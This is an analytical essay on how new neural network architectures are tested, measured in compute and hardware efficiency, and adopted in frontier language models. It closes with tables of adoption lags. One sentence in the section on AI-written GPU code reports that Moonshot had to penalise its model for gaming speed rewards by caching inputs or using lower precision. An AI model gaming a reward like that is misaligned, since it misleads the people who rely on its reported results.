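Attention Residuals did very badly in the Tencent test, yet its inventors at the Chinese developer Moonshot later built it into Kimi K3, as *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) documents. In a standard transformer, the residual stream is a plain sum, so every earlier layer's output has the same weight. With Attention Residuals, the weights vary. Each layer l has a learned query vector wₗ, and the weight on the output vᵢ of an earlier layer is

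αᵢ = softmax over i of (wₗ · RMSNorm(vᵢ))

The layer's input is then the sum of the vᵢ, each multiplied by its weight. This is ordinary attention applied to layers instead of tokens. Keeping every layer's output takes a lot of memory in large training runs, so a block version divides the layers into about eight groups, adds up the outputs within each group, and attends to the totals.

Moonshot's own report, *Attention Residuals* (2026), tests the design at five sizes, from 194 million to 528 million active parameters (those the model uses for any one token). Both versions of the design beat the baseline at every size, although Moonshot chose the settings to suit the baseline. In the Tencent test, however, the same idea raised the loss by 13 percent and cut accuracy by six points.

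Model size can't easily explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues point out that Moonshot reported its gains for large mixture-of-experts models, but Moonshot's smallest model used far fewer parameters per token than theirs. The mixture-of-experts layers could still explain the difference, since Moonshot's model had them and theirs didn't.

The implementations also differ. *Attention Residuals* specifies that the query vectors must start at zero, so that every earlier layer begins with equal weight, and reports that this prevents unstable training. The Tencent version starts them at small random values and divides the scores by √d, where d is the width of the vectors. The random start is probably harmless, because with d at 2,048 the divisor is about 45 and the starting scores are about 0.02, which makes the weights nearly equal anyway. The divisor seems more likely to have caused the failure,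 because it applies throughout training. A query has to grow 45 times as large to concentrate as sharply on one layer. Neither team tested whether the divisor was the cause.

Both studies also tested versions of two other methods. DenseFormer, which gives earlier layers learned weights that don't depend on the text, made no detectable difference in either. A refined version of HyperConnections improved results in Moonshot's test, while a simplified version made them worse in Tencent's. The results match for the simple method and differ for the ones that are harder to reproduce, so the differences are more likely to come from the training recipe or the code than from the ideas.

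### Gains measured in compute

In Moonshot's largest test in that series, the new design lowered the loss from 1.714 to 1.692, according to the fitted curves. It's hard to tell from those numbers whether the improvement matters. A compute-equivalent gain is a more useful measure. If a new design needs only C/f of training compute to match what the old design achieves with C, the gain is f.

*Attention Residuals* gives the baseline's loss as

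L = 1.891 × C^(−0.057)

where C is in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. The block version reached 1.692 with 5.6 of these units. Setting L to 1.692 in the baseline's formula and solving for C gives about 7.0. The gain is 7.0/5.6, or 1.25, so a developer who kept the ordinary residual stream would need 25 percent more compute to do equally well.

A drop of 0.022 in loss corresponds to a gain that large because doubling the compute lowers the baseline's loss by only about 4 percent. For the same reason, small errors in the loss produce large errors in the gain. Narang and colleagues found a spread of 0.005 between short runs of their baseline. If the figure of 1.692 were off by that much, the gain could be as low as 1.19 or as high as 1.32. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) uses a steadier method, averaging the ratio over four model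 sizes.

Moonshot then trained two versions of a 48-billion-parameter model (3 billion active) on 1.4 trillion tokens, one with the change and one without. The modified version did better on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The biggest improvement was 7.5 points, or about 15 more correct answers, on GPQA-Diamond, a set of only 198 hard science questions.

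Another developer has since found a similar gain. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the block version lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. MMLU-Pro scores rose by about three points, whereas Moonshot had seen no change on that benchmark. The two developers found similar improvements in loss but different benchmark gains, which is a reason to trust the overall gain more than any single benchmark result.

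### Which gains grow with scale

An improvement of 25 percent is useful, but far smaller than the transformer's advantage over earlier networks. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used compute-equivalent gains to identify the sources of a decade of progress. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

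Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from a small transformer and found that most gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped, so the measured total gain over an older network was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate figures. Combining the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

The team then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to see whether the gains changed with scale. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the standard recurrent network before 2017. After subtracting 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, the transformer's loss fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) and the LSTM's as C^(−0.067). Because the exponents differ, the compute saved depends on the target loss. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute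 than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one.

Most later changes, by contrast, save roughly the same proportion of compute at any size. When the team reversed four changes made to the transformer since 2017, including those to the activation function and the method of normalisation, the exponent changed only slightly, from −0.093 to −0.089.

Extending the curves to 2023 training budgets gives a total gain of 3,360 times. The move from LSTM to transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and amount of data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else the team counted for a factor of about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, where factors add instead of multiplying, the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the gain.

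These totals are rough because they extrapolate from experiments that used around 10¹⁷ operations at most to a 2023 budget above 10²². If the difference between the two curves' exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be between 485 and 35,860, and a less favourable way of drawing the curves widens the range much further. The ranking of the factors is more reliable than the numbers, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the two largest still accounted for most of the progress under these variations.

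The result gives some support to inventors who say that a design that disappoints in a small test may still do well in larger models. A design whose advantage grows with scale can look ordinary in a small model, so a test like Tencent's could miss it. But the inventor of any failed design could make this argument, and there is little evidence for it in the record. Among the architectural changes in this set, only the original transformer showed a clearly growing advantage. The exponents for Attention Residuals and its baseline are 0.058 and 0.057, so its gain looks roughly constant. An inventor who expects a losing design to win at scale should be able to show that the gap shrinks as the models grow.

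*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2023), an older comparison by Tay and colleagues, tested ten families of architecture at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best design at one size was not always the best at another. As Zhao and colleagues note, it also found a systematic gap between performance on the training objective and performance on downstream tasks.

### Replacements and hybrids against full attention

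The most informative older test of designs that replace attention is *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024). Waleffe and colleagues trained a transformer and pure Mamba models, each with 8 billion parameters, on the same data. The Mamba models matched the transformer on many tasks but did worse on those that required copying from the text or learning from examples in it, such as looking up a person's number in a phone book.

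They also trained a hybrid in which 43 percent of the layers were Mamba-2, 7 percent were attention and the rest were feed-forward. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. The replacement therefore had a clear weakness at a size developers could take seriously, but adding a small amount of attention largely fixed it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot made a similar comparison in *Kimi Linear* (October 2025). They used the same recipe to train a full-attention model and a hybrid with an improved form of linear attention in three quarters of its attention layers. Both models had 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU-Pro, the hybrid scored 51.0, the full-attention model 47.2, and a hybrid with an older kind of linear layer 47.9. Most of the gain on that test therefore came from the new layer,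 and little from combining linear and full attention.

The team also varied the mix in a smaller model, keeping the compute fixed. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss, so lower is again better.

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 (full attention only) | 5.77 |
| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

The difference between using one and three linear-attention layers per full-attention layer is too small to mean much, so three is preferable only because it is more efficient to run. With 15, the mix no longer beats full attention. When the results are converted to loss, the best mix beats full attention by about 0.02, which is similar to the improvement of Attention Residuals over its own baseline.

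*Kimi Linear* also reports that, in tiny two-layer networks, the new layer learned to reverse a string of tokens, recall values paired with earlier keys, and keep track of several stacks of items. Mamba-2 failed all three tasks. Networks that small differ greatly from language models, but Mamba-2's recall failure is consistent with what Waleffe and colleagues found at 8 billion parameters.

Moonshot was testing its own design, and more recent work suggests the advantage may depend on how long training lasts. *Complex KDA* (2026), which extends the same layer, found that small recurrent and hybrid models lost some of their lead over the transformer when trained on far more data than the compute-optimal amount. The decline doesn't show up clearly in the fitted exponents, and the experiments didn't include runs with about ten times more compute.

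This matters because developers often train well past that point to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. A common rule of thumb for the best use of compute is 20 training tokens per parameter. Kimi Linear's main comparison used about 470 tokens per active parameter, and the hybrid still performed better. But the figure is only 29 if all 48 billion parameters are counted, and it isn't obvious which count is right for a mixture-of-experts model.

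## Hardware fit, measured in speed and memory

Most of the tests above compare designs at equal computation, which researchers usually measure by counting arithmetic operations. But developers pay for time on chips, and a design that needs fewer operations than a transformer can still take many times longer. This happens because chips perform some operations much faster than others and often spend more time fetching numbers from memory than multiplying them.

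Lavin (2024) measured the effect for image-recognition networks. Efficiency is the ideal running time (the number of operations divided by the chip's peak speed) divided by the actual running time. EfficientNet, a family of networks known for needing few operations, reached 5 to 8 percent efficiency. Lavin's own design, with code written specially for its blocks, reached 47 to 55 percent on the same chip.

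### Operations per byte

Developers train and run most large language models on GPUs. A common one, Nvidia's H100, contains units called Tensor Cores, which only multiply matrices together. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* puts their speed at about 990 trillion operations per second. The chip's general-purpose cores perform about 67 trillion, though with more precise numbers. A layer that can't be written as matrix multiplication has to use these slower cores, so its peak speed is roughly one-fifteenth as high.

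Memory can be an even bigger obstacle. A GPU has a small amount of fast memory on the chip and a much larger main memory beside it. *FlashKAT* (Raffel and Chen, 2025) reports delays on an older Nvidia chip of 29 clock cycles for the fast shared memory and 466 for main memory. How much this difference matters depends on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory.

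Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations and moves 3n² numbers (two matrices in, one out). At two bytes per number, the intensity is n/3, or about 1,365 for matrices 4,096 wide. Adding the same two matrices takes one operation for every six bytes, an intensity of 0.17. The roofline formula turns intensity into a speed limit:

attainable speed = min(peak speed, intensity × memory bandwidth)

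Each second, an H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations and move about 3.35 trillion bytes, so a program must do about 295 operations per byte moved to use the chip's full arithmetic speed. A program that does fewer is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic units wouldn't speed it up.

Suppose a layer needs a trillion operations at an intensity of 1,000, and a proposed substitute needs half as many at an intensity of 10. The original layer can run at full speed and takes about 1 millisecond. The substitute can't exceed 33.5 trillion operations per second, so it takes about 15 milliseconds despite needing half the operations.

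### The memory cost of a long conversation

The KV cache holds a key and a value for every token, in every layer, for every head that has its own. Its size is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

A model with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes of KV cache per token. At a million tokens, that comes to about 328 GB for a single conversation, which is more than four H100s can hold.

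lambpetros, in *What Actually Works*, an essay on which designs reached production, puts the cache of a 70-billion-parameter model at hundreds of gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. That is right only if all 64 heads of such a model keep their own keys and values, which takes about 344 GB. With grouped-query attention and 8 shared sets, the figure is 43 GB.

Even a 43 GB cache takes an H100 about 13 milliseconds to read, and it must be read again for every new token. Each cached number is used in one multiplication and one addition per head that uses it. The intensity is therefore about 1 without sharing and about 8 when eight heads share each set, both far below the H100's 295. Halving the cache would nearly double the speed of attention, while halving the arithmetic wouldn't speed it up. Serving many users at once doesn't help much either, because they can share each reading of the model's parameters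 but every conversation has its own cache.

A linear attention head instead keeps a matrix, typically 128 × 128, or 16,384 numbers. An ordinary head stores 256 numbers per token (128 for the key and 128 for the value), so the matrix takes as much space as 64 cached tokens. The linear head needs less memory for any text longer than that, which is about a short paragraph or two.

The memory saved in a real model depends on what the linear layers replace. Kimi K3, Moonshot's predecessor to K3.1 Pro, has 69 linear layers and 24 layers of multi-head latent attention, which already compresses the cache about 42-fold. codepointer calculates that the linear layers take up 222 MiB per request, however long the text is. Kimi K3 therefore uses more memory than an all-attention version would until the text reaches about 2,900 tokens. At a million tokens, it needs about 28 GB and the all-attention version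 107 GB. The all-attention version cannot need more than 93/24, or about 3.9, times as much memory as Kimi K3, because Kimi K3's 24 attention layers also add to their cache as the text grows.

Linear layers make it harder for a server to reuse earlier work. A typical request to a coding agent might add 4,000 tokens to a history of 400,000, and with reuse the server doesn't have to process that history again. The server can cut off an ordinary KV cache at almost any token, but a linear layer overwrites its matrix as it goes, so the server has to save copies of the matrix. Memory use then grows with length, as Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) point out in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos*. The serving program vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens or so. At the size above, a million tokens would require about 7 GB of copies, which still leaves most of the memory saving.

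### Reordering the same computation

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in May 2022, made ordinary attention faster without changing its result. Earlier code computed the whole table of scores, wrote it to main memory, then read it back to apply softmax. For 10,000 tokens, the table takes 200 MB per head per layer. FlashAttention loads small blocks of queries, keys and values into on-chip memory, adds each block's contribution to the output, and discards the scores.

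Softmax divides by a total over all the scores, but the program has to start computing the output before it has seen them all. FlashAttention keeps a running maximum and a running total, and rescales the partial output whenever they change. The final output is the same as standard attention's, apart from rounding. According to lambpetros, attention ran two to four times faster and used 10 to 20 times less memory on long texts. The number of operations didn't fall. FlashAttention also made attention harder to replace, because any substitute now had to beat a much faster baseline.

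Linear attention also needed its computation reordered. In its simplest form, the layer updates its matrix once per token, so a million-token text takes a million sequential steps. Each step multiplies vectors with vectors or with a matrix, which Tensor Cores can't do efficiently. When the whole text is available from the start, as in training, chunked algorithms can split it into short blocks, process the tokens in each block together as matrices, and update the state only once per block. FlashKDA, the code that Moonshot published for Kimi Delta Attention (the linear layer in Kimi Linear and Kimi K3), uses blocks of 16 tokens, which reduces a million steps to 62,500.

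Chen and colleagues count the operations and bytes for both forms. With head size D, a single-token step takes about 7D² operations and moves 8D² bytes, an intensity of 0.875. A block of C tokens takes

12C³ + 8C²D + 6CD² operations and 8C² + 22CD bytes

With C = 16 and D = 128 the intensity is 40. The roofline limit is therefore about 46 times higher, although the layer remains memory-bound on an H100. (Chunking can't speed up generation, when the next tokens don't exist yet. The saving there comes from the small size of the state.)

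Moonshot also changed the layer itself to suit the chip. Kimi Delta Attention makes old content fade by multiplying each row of the state by a factor between 0 and 1, and the chunked calculation has to divide by the product of these factors. In Kimi Linear, a factor could be so close to zero that the division overflowed, so the code needed a slow workaround. In Kimi K3, no factor can fall below e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067. Sixteen such factors multiply to about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, which the chip's 16-bit format can still represent, so every block can be computed as a dense matrix multiplication. However, this limit prevents the layer from erasing a row completely in one step.

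Other developers can't copy all of this. As codepointer notes, the published FlashKDA code processes prompts but lacks the backward pass needed for training and the code for generating tokens. Outsiders can still use the layer without Moonshot's private optimisations, because the open-source library flash-linear-attention includes it.

### Capsule networks and neural ODEs

Capsule networks, which Sabour and colleagues introduced in 2017, were designed to improve how image recognition handles rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole. Small groups of neurons represent parts, and a procedure called routing by agreement decides which larger objects they belong to. *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (Barham and Isard, 2019) describes how hard these networks were to run. According to a blog post about the paper (acolyer, 2019), their operations ran reasonably well on ordinary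 processors but badly on GPUs and similar chips.

Barham and Isard tried tools that generate GPU code automatically. One tool searched for an hour and still produced code that ran eight times slower than it should have, even though the task was an ordinary image-processing operation rather than a capsule. Another tool took about 17 minutes to beat hand-tuned code for one piece of a network, but a full network has many such pieces. The fastest way to run capsules was to assemble them from operations the standard software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

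The measurements make a good case that missing software held capsule networks back, but they don't establish that the networks would have succeeded with better software. lambpetros blames the design itself, arguing that routing by agreement imposed a structure on the network instead of letting it learn one.

A paper on neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs) won a best-paper award at a leading conference in 2018. Neural ODEs replace a fixed stack of layers with an equation for how the network's state changes over continuous time, and a numerical solver computes the final state by evaluating a network repeatedly. lambpetros found no evidence of large-scale use in language models and attributes this to the solver's steps having to run in sequence. That explanation is incomplete, because a transformer's layers also run in sequence and each solver step can consist of the same dense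 multiplications. The extra computation comes from the number of steps, which can be large or vary with the input, and faster code for each step would not reduce that number.

### Networks of learned curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are a more relevant case because Liu and colleagues, who proposed them in 2024, presented them as interpretable. Each connection in a KAN applies a learned curve to its input, whereas a connection in an ordinary layer multiplies its input by one learned number. People can plot the curve and sometimes recognise it as a familiar formula.

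The curves are usually splines, made of polynomial pieces joined smoothly. By Raffel and Chen's formulas, a KAN with cubic curves on a grid of three intervals needs 204 operations and nine parameters per connection, while an ordinary layer needs two operations and one parameter. The usual way to evaluate a cubic spline also takes three passes, each using the result of the one before. Mysore (2026), in *InKAN*, found that evaluating the splines took 91 percent of a KAN layer's running time, and *KANtize* (2026) reports up to 98 percent.

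Better code makes KANs much faster. Mysore replaced the three passes with a single formula that gives the same curves, and the layer ran 2.8 to 3.5 times faster than other KAN code on an H100. An ordinary network was still more accurate on two of three image sets. *PolyKAN* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) speeds up KANs that use polynomials instead of splines. It combines many small GPU programs into a few large ones and stores the polynomials in lookup tables, which made training 1.4 to 12 times faster than its baseline. The paper puts the usual speed gap between KANs and ordinary networks of similar size at about tenfold, but that figure uses a different baseline, so a twelvefold gain doesn't mean that KANs have caught up.

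(Small tests can even point the other way. In *Concurrent training methods for Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2025), a KAN on a single processor thread trained 7.5 times faster than a standard MATLAB neural network on a GPU. The problem was so small that the GPU gave the MATLAB network only a 3.5-fold advantage over an ordinary processor.)

The most careful comparison with ordinary layers is by Raffel and Chen. They studied an image transformer with KAN-style feed-forward layers, which needs only slightly more operations than the standard version but trained up to 123 times slower. To test whether arithmetic was the cause, they made the chip repeat the arithmetic in the learned functions eight times, and the running time didn't change.

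Nearly all the delay was in the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust each parameter. The learned functions have few parameters, so a huge number of parallel threads had to add their results to the same few numbers in main memory, one at a time. Raffel and Chen rewrote the code so that groups of threads first combined their results on the chip. Training became up to 86.5 times faster, with the same accuracy.

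They put the remaining gap at about 25 percent. Their throughput figures are a little worse, at 27 to 30 percent fewer images per second, so the same training run takes 36 to 42 percent longer. But the KAN-style model was more accurate at all three sizes, by 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points over the better-trained standard models.

However, this design runs well partly because it drops most of what made KANs readable. It keeps the ordinary weight matrix and shares each learned function among a large group of inputs. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a full KAN would learn about 2.4 million functions, while the transformer version learns eight.

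Full KANs do fit FPGAs, which are chips with many small lookup tables and circuits that engineers can rewire. *KANELÉ* (Hoang, Gupta and Harris, 2025) stored each learned curve in such tables, so the chip only had to look up values and add them. This version ran up to 2,700 times faster than an earlier FPGA implementation whose developers had concluded that KANs were impractical. *Ultrafast On-Chip Online Learning via Spline Locality in Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) applies a similar approach to training. Only a few pieces of a spline matter for any given input, and the usual GPU code makes poor use of this.

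These networks are very small compared with language models. The tables grow exponentially with the number of bits per input. Hoang and colleagues had to prune heavily and lose some accuracy even to recognise handwritten digits.

### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by 1989, but ordinary processors were too slow at multiplying matrices. Deep networks became practical only after people repurposed graphics chips (GPUs) to run them. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

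Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned LISP and Prolog, which suited logical rules but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialised, since a new chip took two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about generative AI, where chips built for transformers could hold back text diffusion.

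As Hooker acknowledges, it's hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Better code written later gives a partial test, because the software improves while the idea and the chip stay the same. If poor software was the main obstacle, the design should do better once good code exists.

Linear attention passes this test. After chunked algorithms turned it into matrix multiplication, developers used it in most layers of several leading open-weight models. KANs haven't passed, since lambpetros found no large-scale deployment as of December 2025. But that was only seven months after *FlashKAT* appeared, and its faster code didn't fully close the gap. Pure Mamba shows that hardware fit alone isn't enough. Its inventors released fast GPU code with the design, but it still did worse than hybrids in Waleffe and colleagues' comparison because it was worse at copying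 from the text.

lambpetros makes a stronger claim, that compatibility with GPUs predicts adoption better than small-scale benchmarks do (and that the cost of integrating a design predicts how long adoption takes). The trouble is that compatibility changes. Mixture of experts involves irregular memory access, which GPUs handle badly, and it became practical at scale after engineers wrote special code for it. In December 2025 the same essay described hybrids as niche because of their complexity. Within a year they were among the largest open-weight models. An assessment of hardware fit made before anyone has tried to write good code is therefore weak evidence against a design.

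Researchers can influence the hardware too. The 2023 paper *First Tragedy, then Parse* draws on Hooker's argument and recommends developing algorithms for upcoming chips, partly to create demand for them. That may help networks in which most weights are zero, one route to interpretability, because GPUs have had trouble exploiting scattered zeros. For the next few years, though, a new design's best chance is probably to follow linear attention and find a form that consists mostly of dense matrix multiplications, because today's chips suit that operation more than they suit the transformer itself.

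### Whether AI can write the missing code

Few people have the skills to write fast GPU code, so a design from a small research group can easily go without it. AI models could change this. Dao (2025), the lead author of FlashAttention, argued in the talk *DSL for GPU Kernels & Automatic Kernel Authoring with LLMs* that programming languages made for GPU code save researchers' time and are easier for language models to write.

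By 2026 at least one frontier developer, Moonshot, was training its model to write GPU programs. codepointer reports that Moonshot scored Kimi K3's programs for correctness and for speed against experts' code. The task suits this kind of training because a computer can check both automatically. Moonshot also had to penalise tricks such as storing the inputs or using less precise numbers, so a reported speed-up from AI-written code needs checking before anyone relies on it.

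This is evidence of effort and growing skill, but it does not show that AI-written code has brought an unusual layer into a frontier model. Still, an AI agent could plausibly do work like the fix in *FlashKAT*, because the code was correct but slow, profiling revealed the cause, and the new version could be checked against the original program's output. If agents can do this routinely, small groups will be able to test their designs fairly at much lower cost.

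A developer needs more than a fast layer. Kimi K3 also required new software to save and restore its states between requests, and MiniMax has complained about the immature infrastructure around linear attention. AI can help write this software too, but a mistake in it affects the whole service and is harder to catch with an automatic test. Some disadvantages will remain however good the code is. A spline KAN with nine parameters per connection has nine times as many to store as an ordinary layer of the same width, so it must be smaller or better, or readable enough that a developer will accept the extra memory.

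## Which proposals reached frontier models, and how long it took

No documented frontier model has replaced the transformer with a design proposed as a substitute. Of thirteen well-known attempts, two have reached frontier models, both as components used alongside attention. Changes to one part of the transformer are adopted far more often, typically about a year and a half after the first paper, although lists of such changes tend to leave out the failures.

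### Thirty proposals and their dates

The list below is curated from designs that come up repeatedly when people discuss what might replace or improve the transformer. A random sample of architecture papers would contain many more failures. An asterisk marks a proposal that fails the attention rule because a leading model used it before it had attracted unusual attention. These marks are based on judgements about how people received each paper, not on citation counts.

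A model counts as frontier here if it was a leading developer's main model and competed with the best closed or open-weight models of its time. Models released before 2026 are dated by their developers' own reports or releases. The 2026 dates come from the *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a secondary record. Lags are differences between calendar months.

Several of the designs are new to this account:

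- A neural Turing machine is a recurrent network with a separate memory that it learns to read and write.
- Liquid networks have neurons whose speed of response depends on the input.
- S4 is the state space model that Mamba improved on.
- Hyena replaces attention with very long convolutions, which are weighted sums over nearby positions.
- RetNet is a form of linear attention in which old content fades at a fixed rate.
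- xLSTM modernises the LSTM.
- Titans adds a memory that keeps learning while people use the model.
- A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once, an idea from the Universal Transformer of 2018.
- The Differential Transformer subtracts one set of attention weights from another to cancel out noise.

| Proposal | First paper | Type | First documented frontier use | Lag (months) | Outcome |
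|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing machine | Oct 2014 | Replacement | None | – | Abandoned |
| Transformer | Jun 2017 | Replacement | OpenAI's first GPT, Jun 2018 | 12 | Throughout |
| Capsule networks | Oct 2017 | Replacement | None | – | Abandoned |
| Neural ODEs | Jun 2018 | Replacement | None | – | Abandoned |
| Liquid networks | Jun 2020 | Replacement | None | – | Abandoned in original form |
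| Linear attention, including Performer | Jun 2020 | Replacement | MiniMax-01, Jan 2025 | 55 | Component |
| Text diffusion | Jul 2021 | Replacement | None | – | Open |
| S4 | Oct 2021 | Replacement | None | – | Abandoned in favour of Mamba |
| Hyena | Feb 2023 | Replacement | None | – | Open |
| RWKV | May 2023 | Replacement | None | – | Open |
| RetNet | Jul 2023 | Replacement | None | – | Open |
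| Mamba | Dec 2023 | Replacement | Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, May 2025 | 17 | Component |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold networks | Apr 2024 | Replacement | None | – | Open |
| xLSTM | May 2024 | Replacement | None | – | Open |
| Titans | Dec 2024 | Replacement | None | – | Open |
| Mixture of experts | Jan 2017 | Modification | Google's GLaM, Dec 2021 | 59 | Throughout |
| Looped transformer | Jul 2018 | Modification | GLM-5.4, Nov 2026 | 100 | Component |
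| RMSNorm* | Oct 2019 | Modification | DeepMind's Gopher, Dec 2021 | 26 | Throughout |
| Multi-query attention* | Nov 2019 | Modification | Google's PaLM, Apr 2022 | 29 | Throughout |
| SwiGLU* | Feb 2020 | Modification | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 26 | Throughout |
| QK-Norm* | Oct 2020 | Modification | Alibaba's Qwen3, Apr 2025 | 54 | Throughout |
| Rotary positions* | Apr 2021 | Modification | PaLM, Apr 2022 | 12 | Throughout |
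| Grouped-query attention* | May 2023 | Modification | Meta's Llama 2, Jul 2023 | 2 | Throughout |
| Multi-head latent attention* | May 2024 | Modification | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 0 | Throughout |
| Hyper-connections | Sep 2024 | Modification | DeepSeek V4, Apr 2026 | 19 | Throughout, in a revised form |
| Differential Transformer | Oct 2024 | Modification | None | – | Open |
| Gated DeltaNet | Dec 2024 | Modification | Alibaba's 397B Qwen, Feb 2026 | 14 | Component |
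| DeepSeek Sparse Attention* | Sep 2025 | Modification | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Sep 2025 | 0 | Throughout |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Oct 2025 | Modification | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 9 | Component |
| Attention Residuals | Early 2026 | Modification | Kimi K3, Jul 2026 | 2–6 | Throughout |

Some of the lags depend heavily on which models count as frontier. Mamba's is 17 months if it ends with Hunyuan-TurboS, a 560-billion-parameter hybrid. It would be three months if AI21's much smaller Jamba counted, and 30 if the first frontier case were NVIDIA's largest Nemotron 3. The Differential Transformer would have a lag of 21 months if the Korean developer Motif's 314-billion-parameter model of July 2026 qualified. Looping could have a lag of 14 months if Google's ALBERT counted. ALBERT reused one layer's weights throughout and led several rankings of language understanding in 2019, but it was built to analyse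 text and could not hold a conversation or write an essay.

### How often replacements succeeded

The transformer and the neural Turing machine were proposals to improve on earlier recurrent networks, so they don't count as attempts to replace the transformer. Of the other thirteen proposals, two have become components of frontier models, but none has become the main operation throughout one.

| Group | Proposals | Used throughout | Used at all | Used within 2 years | Used within 5 years | Median lag of those used |
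|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to replace the transformer | 13 | 0 | 2 | 8% | 23% | 36 months |
| The same, plus the transformer and neural Turing machine | 15 | 1 | 3 | 13% | 26% | 17 months |
| Modifications | 15 | 11 | 14 | 53% | 92% | 16.5 months |
| Modifications that pass the attention rule | 7 | 3 | 6 | 57% | 79% | 16.5 months |

The two-year and five-year columns show cumulative incidence, which adjusts for proposals too recent to have been tracked for the full period. Both columns count use as a component as adoption. Abandoned designs stay in the denominator because anyone can check in December 2026 that no documented frontier model uses them. This avoids dating each abandonment, which the three-year test does badly. That test would probably have classed linear attention as abandoned in mid-2023, nineteen months before MiniMax-01 used it, and looping as abandoned by 2022.

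The five-year figure for replacements depends heavily on one success. Linear attention reached a frontier model at 55 months, when only six of the thirteen replacements had been around long enough to count, so it added 15 points to the figure. Without it, the figure would still be 8 percent.

None of the thirteen attempts produced a full replacement, but the chance of success could still be above zero. If each attempt had an independent 21 percent chance, all thirteen would still fail about one time in twenty. The attempts are also far from independent, because they all faced the same entrenched software. The newest has had only two years to succeed.

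Grouping related designs changes the number of proposed replacements, but none has replaced attention under any of these counts. RWKV, RetNet and xLSTM are closely related to linear attention, and S4 and Mamba are both state space models. Grouping them this way reduces thirteen proposals to nine families, two of which are used as components. Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, counted here as modifications, could also count as replacements because they are linear attention layers, even though developers mix them with ordinary attention. Adding those two to the ungrouped list would make fifteen proposed replacements, four of which have become components.

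The list also leaves out many failed attempts. Gwern's bibliography alone contains dozens of papers on cheaper attention, and counting each as a separate proposal would push the component rate well below two in thirteen. (It would be a mistake to call all the unused designs useless. Hyena's layers, for example, have gone into large models of DNA.)

### Why the success rate for modifications is too high

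Fourteen of the fifteen modifications reached a frontier model. This rate is almost useless for predicting whether a new modification will do the same, because most of the fifteen are famous for having succeeded. RMSNorm, for example, would not be on a list like this if no one had adopted it after its 2019 conference paper.

Narang and colleagues' 2021 test provides a fairer sample for estimating how often new ideas are adopted, because they chose their 40-odd modifications before most of the outcomes were clear. RMSNorm, gated units and mixture of experts have since become common in large models, and one large model now uses looping. That is roughly one idea in ten. The figure is imprecise because they tested several versions of some ideas and a few were already in use, but it is a much better starting point than fourteen out of fifteen.

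The lags are more informative than the rate. In seven of the fourteen cases, the organisation that proposed the change was also the first to use it in a frontier model, and the median lag was nine months. In the other seven, another organisation was first, and the median was 19 months. These groups are too small for a precise comparison, but a shorter lag for the proposing organisation makes sense, since its researchers can test an idea privately before publishing it.

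Fame didn't matter much for the changes that spread furthest. RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary positions and grouped-query attention, all marked with an asterisk, became standard in open-weight models. Each was a small change that an engineer could drop into an existing model. A rule that selects proposals by publicity misses almost all successful changes like these.

Results in independent tests weren't a reliable guide to adoption either. Softpick and HybridNorm, the only two changes to pass Tencent's corrected test, don't appear in any of the gallery's fact sheets for 2026. Tencent's versions of hyper-connections and Attention Residuals did badly, yet DeepSeek and Moonshot built their own versions into models with more than a trillion parameters. By November, variants of hyper-connections had also appeared in models from Motif, Tencent, Baidu and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM series.

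### How mixture of experts became standard

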